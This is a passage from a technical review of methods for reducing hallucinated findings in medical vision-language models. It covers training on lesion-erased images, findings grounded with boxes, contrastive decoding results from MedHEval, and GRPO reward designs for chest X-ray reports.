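3. It trains on 5,000 further examples, which mix these cases with ordinary questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA.

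Most of the benefit came from the first stage, which reached an ESG of 0.741, compared with 0.279 for the same training without edited images. On images from other medical centres, the figures were 0.622 and 0.389. The same stage worked on MedGemma 1.5 4B (0.721 with edited images and 0.374 without), so the effect isn't limited to one model. The finished MedScope-4B reached 0.758 overall, but its results ranged from 0.95 on colonoscopy images to 0.47 on SLAKE's CT and MRI scans.

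Editing leaves traces, so a model can learn to treat any sign of editing as evidence that the lesion is absent. Gurram tested for this by editing healthy tissue with an editing program the model had not seen in training, while leaving the lesion intact. A model trained on images with erased lesions, but none with edits away from the lesion, denied 43.2% of these intact lesions. Adding edits away from the lesion to the training reduced the rate to 16.0%. Adding lesions pasted into healthy images instead left it at 43.2%, and adding both gave 23.2%. These figures come from single training runs, but they clearly support including edits away from the lesion.

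The shortcut had not disappeared completely. When the unfamiliar program edited a ring just outside the lesion, the model reported 12 of 17 intact lesions as absent on chest X-rays, but only 2 of 91 on ultrasound, colonoscopy and brain images. Hospitals don't edit X-rays this way, but part of the model's score on edited chest X-rays may still come from detecting the edits.

MedScope-4B missed all 48 collapsed lungs in Gurram's new image collections. It answered "No" with a probability close to 1, so a referral rule based on confidence would have missed them too. Only 54 of about 7,000 chest X-ray examples in the first training stage included a question about a collapsed lung, and the right answer to 80% of those was "No". Adding patients with and without collapsed lungs to the last stage let the model find 27 of 100 new cases. Adding them to every stage raised this to 53, but that version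 falsely reported a collapse on 5 of 100 X-rays without one and did worse than MedScope-4B on one type of brain tumour.

Each stage takes only about four hours on one graphics processor, but expert outlines for every important disease would cost far more than the computing. The labels can also be wrong, because training marks every erased lesion as absent even though the trainee doctors often still reported the finding. For yes-or-no questions, this method could replace DPO on erased lesions, since DPO did no better in the same study. Gurram didn't test the method on drafted reports, where preference training may still be needed.

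### Reports that mark each finding

A grounded report attaches a region of the image to each finding, usually as a box. If a draft incorrectly includes "Small right pleural effusion", the box directs the doctor to the right side, where they can see that the lung looks normal. Boxes mainly help doctors catch invented and misplaced findings. A box can't mark a finding that the report leaves out, and it can't support "unchanged" without an earlier image.

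*MAIRA-2* (2024) introduced a model that writes a chest X-ray report as a list of findings with boxes. The model generates the box coordinates as tokens, like words. According to *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025), its training relied on large private data sets that link sentences to boxes, which are expensive to create. In one example, a consultant radiologist agreed with the findings but thought two of the boxes were too big.

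Later systems build on this. RadGrounder, the model in *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026), can draw a box or outline the exact area, and it also works on CT slices. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model on both reporting and locating findings. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the expert's box is more than half the total area the two boxes cover. A box that contains the whole lesion but has twice the area of the expert's would fail, although a doctor might find it useful.

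A well-placed box doesn't prove that a finding is real. After a program erased lesions with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, Gurram's first-stage model still reported 45 of them and placed 41 of its boxes where the lesions had been. The generator may have left or recreated some lesion-like tissue there, but if the lesion was gone, the box would have made a false finding look better supported.

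There is little evidence on whether boxes help readers catch errors. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with a mark on the X-ray, but all the advice was correct. When Bernstein and colleagues gave radiologists wrong AI results, they missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, but that session was also their last. False marks on brain scans misled less experienced readers but not the most experienced ones.

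Explanations can also increase trust without improving accuracy. Four of the seven imaging studies in the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* linked explanations to higher trust, while two found little or no effect. A better test would be to plant errors in drafted reports and show boxes to only half of the readers. Until that is done, boxes are a sensible addition to preference training, but hospitals shouldn't assume that the boxes make review safer.

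### Changing how a model generates its answer

Some methods leave the model's weights alone and change how it generates text. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), for example, runs the model on the original image and on a noisy copy. At a common setting, it then gives each possible next token the score

2 × score with the original image − score with the noisy image

Suppose "left" scores 1.0 with the original image and 0.2 with the noisy copy, while "right" scores 0.9 with both. The new scores are 1.8 and 0.9. If these are the only two options, the chance of writing "left" rises from 52% to 71%. VCD is therefore meant to reduce errors that occur when the model relies on stock phrases instead of the image.

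*MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) tested VCD and six other methods on medical images. DoLa compares the model's early and late layers. OPERA penalizes signs that the model relies too heavily on a few earlier tokens, and PAI increases attention to the image. AVISC and DAMRO correct for image tokens that attract unusual amounts of attention, while M3ID strengthens the image's influence as the answer gets longer. The benchmark included no prompting methods.

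The table shows accuracy on closed chest X-ray questions and two measures for 490 drafted reports. "False" is the share of the model's findings that are missing from the radiologist's report, and recall is the share of the radiologist's findings that the model mentioned.

| Method | LLaVA-Med: accuracy | False | Recall | LLaVA-Med-1.5: accuracy | False | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 20.9% | 25.2% | 68.4% | 19.7% | 13.3% |
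| VCD | 69.7% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 21.1% | 14.0% |
| DoLa | 72.3% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 71.4% | 23.9% | 6.3% |
| OPERA | 73.2% | 16.4% | 27.6% | 74.2% | 21.0% | 19.1% |
| AVISC | 71.2% | 22.2% | 31.3% | 66.5% | 19.2% | 11.8% |
| M3ID | 69.1% | 20.7% | 22.9% | 66.7% | 18.2% | 10.7% |
| DAMRO | 70.0% | 19.3% | 31.2% | 65.4% | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| PAI | 72.6% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 73.1% | 24.1% | 7.8% |

No method improved every measure on both models. OPERA was the most accurate on questions, and DAMRO was the only one to improve both report measures on both models, but it lowered LLaVA-Med-1.5's accuracy by 3 points. On questions that also required the patient's history, all seven methods made LLaVA-Med worse. The models are old. Chang and colleagues mostly used recommended settings, so careful tuning might help.

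VCD may have done so little because it doesn't target hallucinations. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined it on everyday photographs. The change VCD made to a "yes" answer separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.523, hardly better than chance. Its gains in captioning came mainly from a filter that removes unlikely tokens, which makes the model choose the most probable word more often. Replacing the contrast with random noise worked at least as well.

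*VGS-Decoding* (2026) adapts the idea to medicine by favouring tokens whose probability falls when the image is degraded. It assumes that degrading the image affects hallucinated tokens less. That assumption would fit "unchanged since the prior study", but "effusion" is also almost certain after "Small left pleural", so its probability would probably change little even when the finding is true.

Gurram tried a related correction, which subtracts the model's score for a plain grey image from its score for the real one. The model then detected 67.5% of intact lesions instead of 50.6%, but its ESG on images from an unfamiliar editing program fell from 0.398 to 0.325. AUROC barely changed, so the correction mostly lowered the threshold for reporting a lesion.

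Prompts are easier to change, but their effects are hard to predict. In Gurram's test of 150 cases, worked examples cut GPT-6 Astra's claim rate on erased lesions from 52.9% to 38.2% and raised its ESG from 0.338 to 0.500. They barely changed Claude Opus 5.5's claim rate and slightly lowered its ESG.

Decoding methods need no new training data, but they slow the model down. *CRoPS* (2026) reports that ordinary generation took 215 seconds, VCD 550 and OPERA 1,947. Many decoding methods also need access to the model's internal calculations, which companies rarely provide for frontier models. A hospital could combine these methods with preference training, but these results don't support using them as a replacement for it.

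### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning can replace preference pairs when a program can score an answer directly. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same input. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. GRPO takes more computing time than DPO on existing pairs, and it can correct only the errors that affect the reward.

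*DobicVLM* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. Its reward is

0.30 × headings + 0.30 × anatomy terms + 0.35 × word overlap + 0.05 × length

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The anatomy score is the share of listed terms, such as "costophrenic angles", that appear in the report. Word overlap compares the report's conclusion with the radiologist's. Suppose the radiologist's conclusion is "Small left pleural effusion" and every draft gets full marks for the other three parts:

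| Draft's conclusion | Word overlap | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Small left pleural effusion" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Small pleural effusion" | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| "Small right pleural effusion" | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| "No pleural effusion" | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The order is sensible, and GRPO can learn from small differences within a group. But naming the wrong side lowers the reward by only 0.09 points, the same as omitting three terms from a ten-term anatomy list. No part of the reward checks the image, and the anatomy score is the same whether the draft describes the heart as normal or enlarged. The reward also requires a "Comparison" heading, which could encourage the model to refer to earlier images it never received.

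*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) rewards the findings more directly. The score is the number of abnormalities listed by both the model and the reference, divided by the number listed by at least one of them. If the reference lists only an effusion, adding an invented fracture halves the score. Leaving out one of two real findings also halves it, so the model can't improve its score just by claiming less. But the reward doesn't check which side the effusion is on or the reasoning that led to the answer.

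Adding location to the reward can help, but it isn't enough on its own. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rewarding only location produced well-placed but duplicated findings, while rewarding only the findings produced correct ones attached to the wrong regions. Both versions did worse than using no reward. The paper's method therefore checks regions, findings and the final report together.

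Gurram's reward came closer to checking the image, because it used experts' outlines to determine whether a lesion was there. After 150 training steps, the average score on the new image collections rose by 0.124, because the gain from finding more real lesions outweighed the loss from making more false claims.
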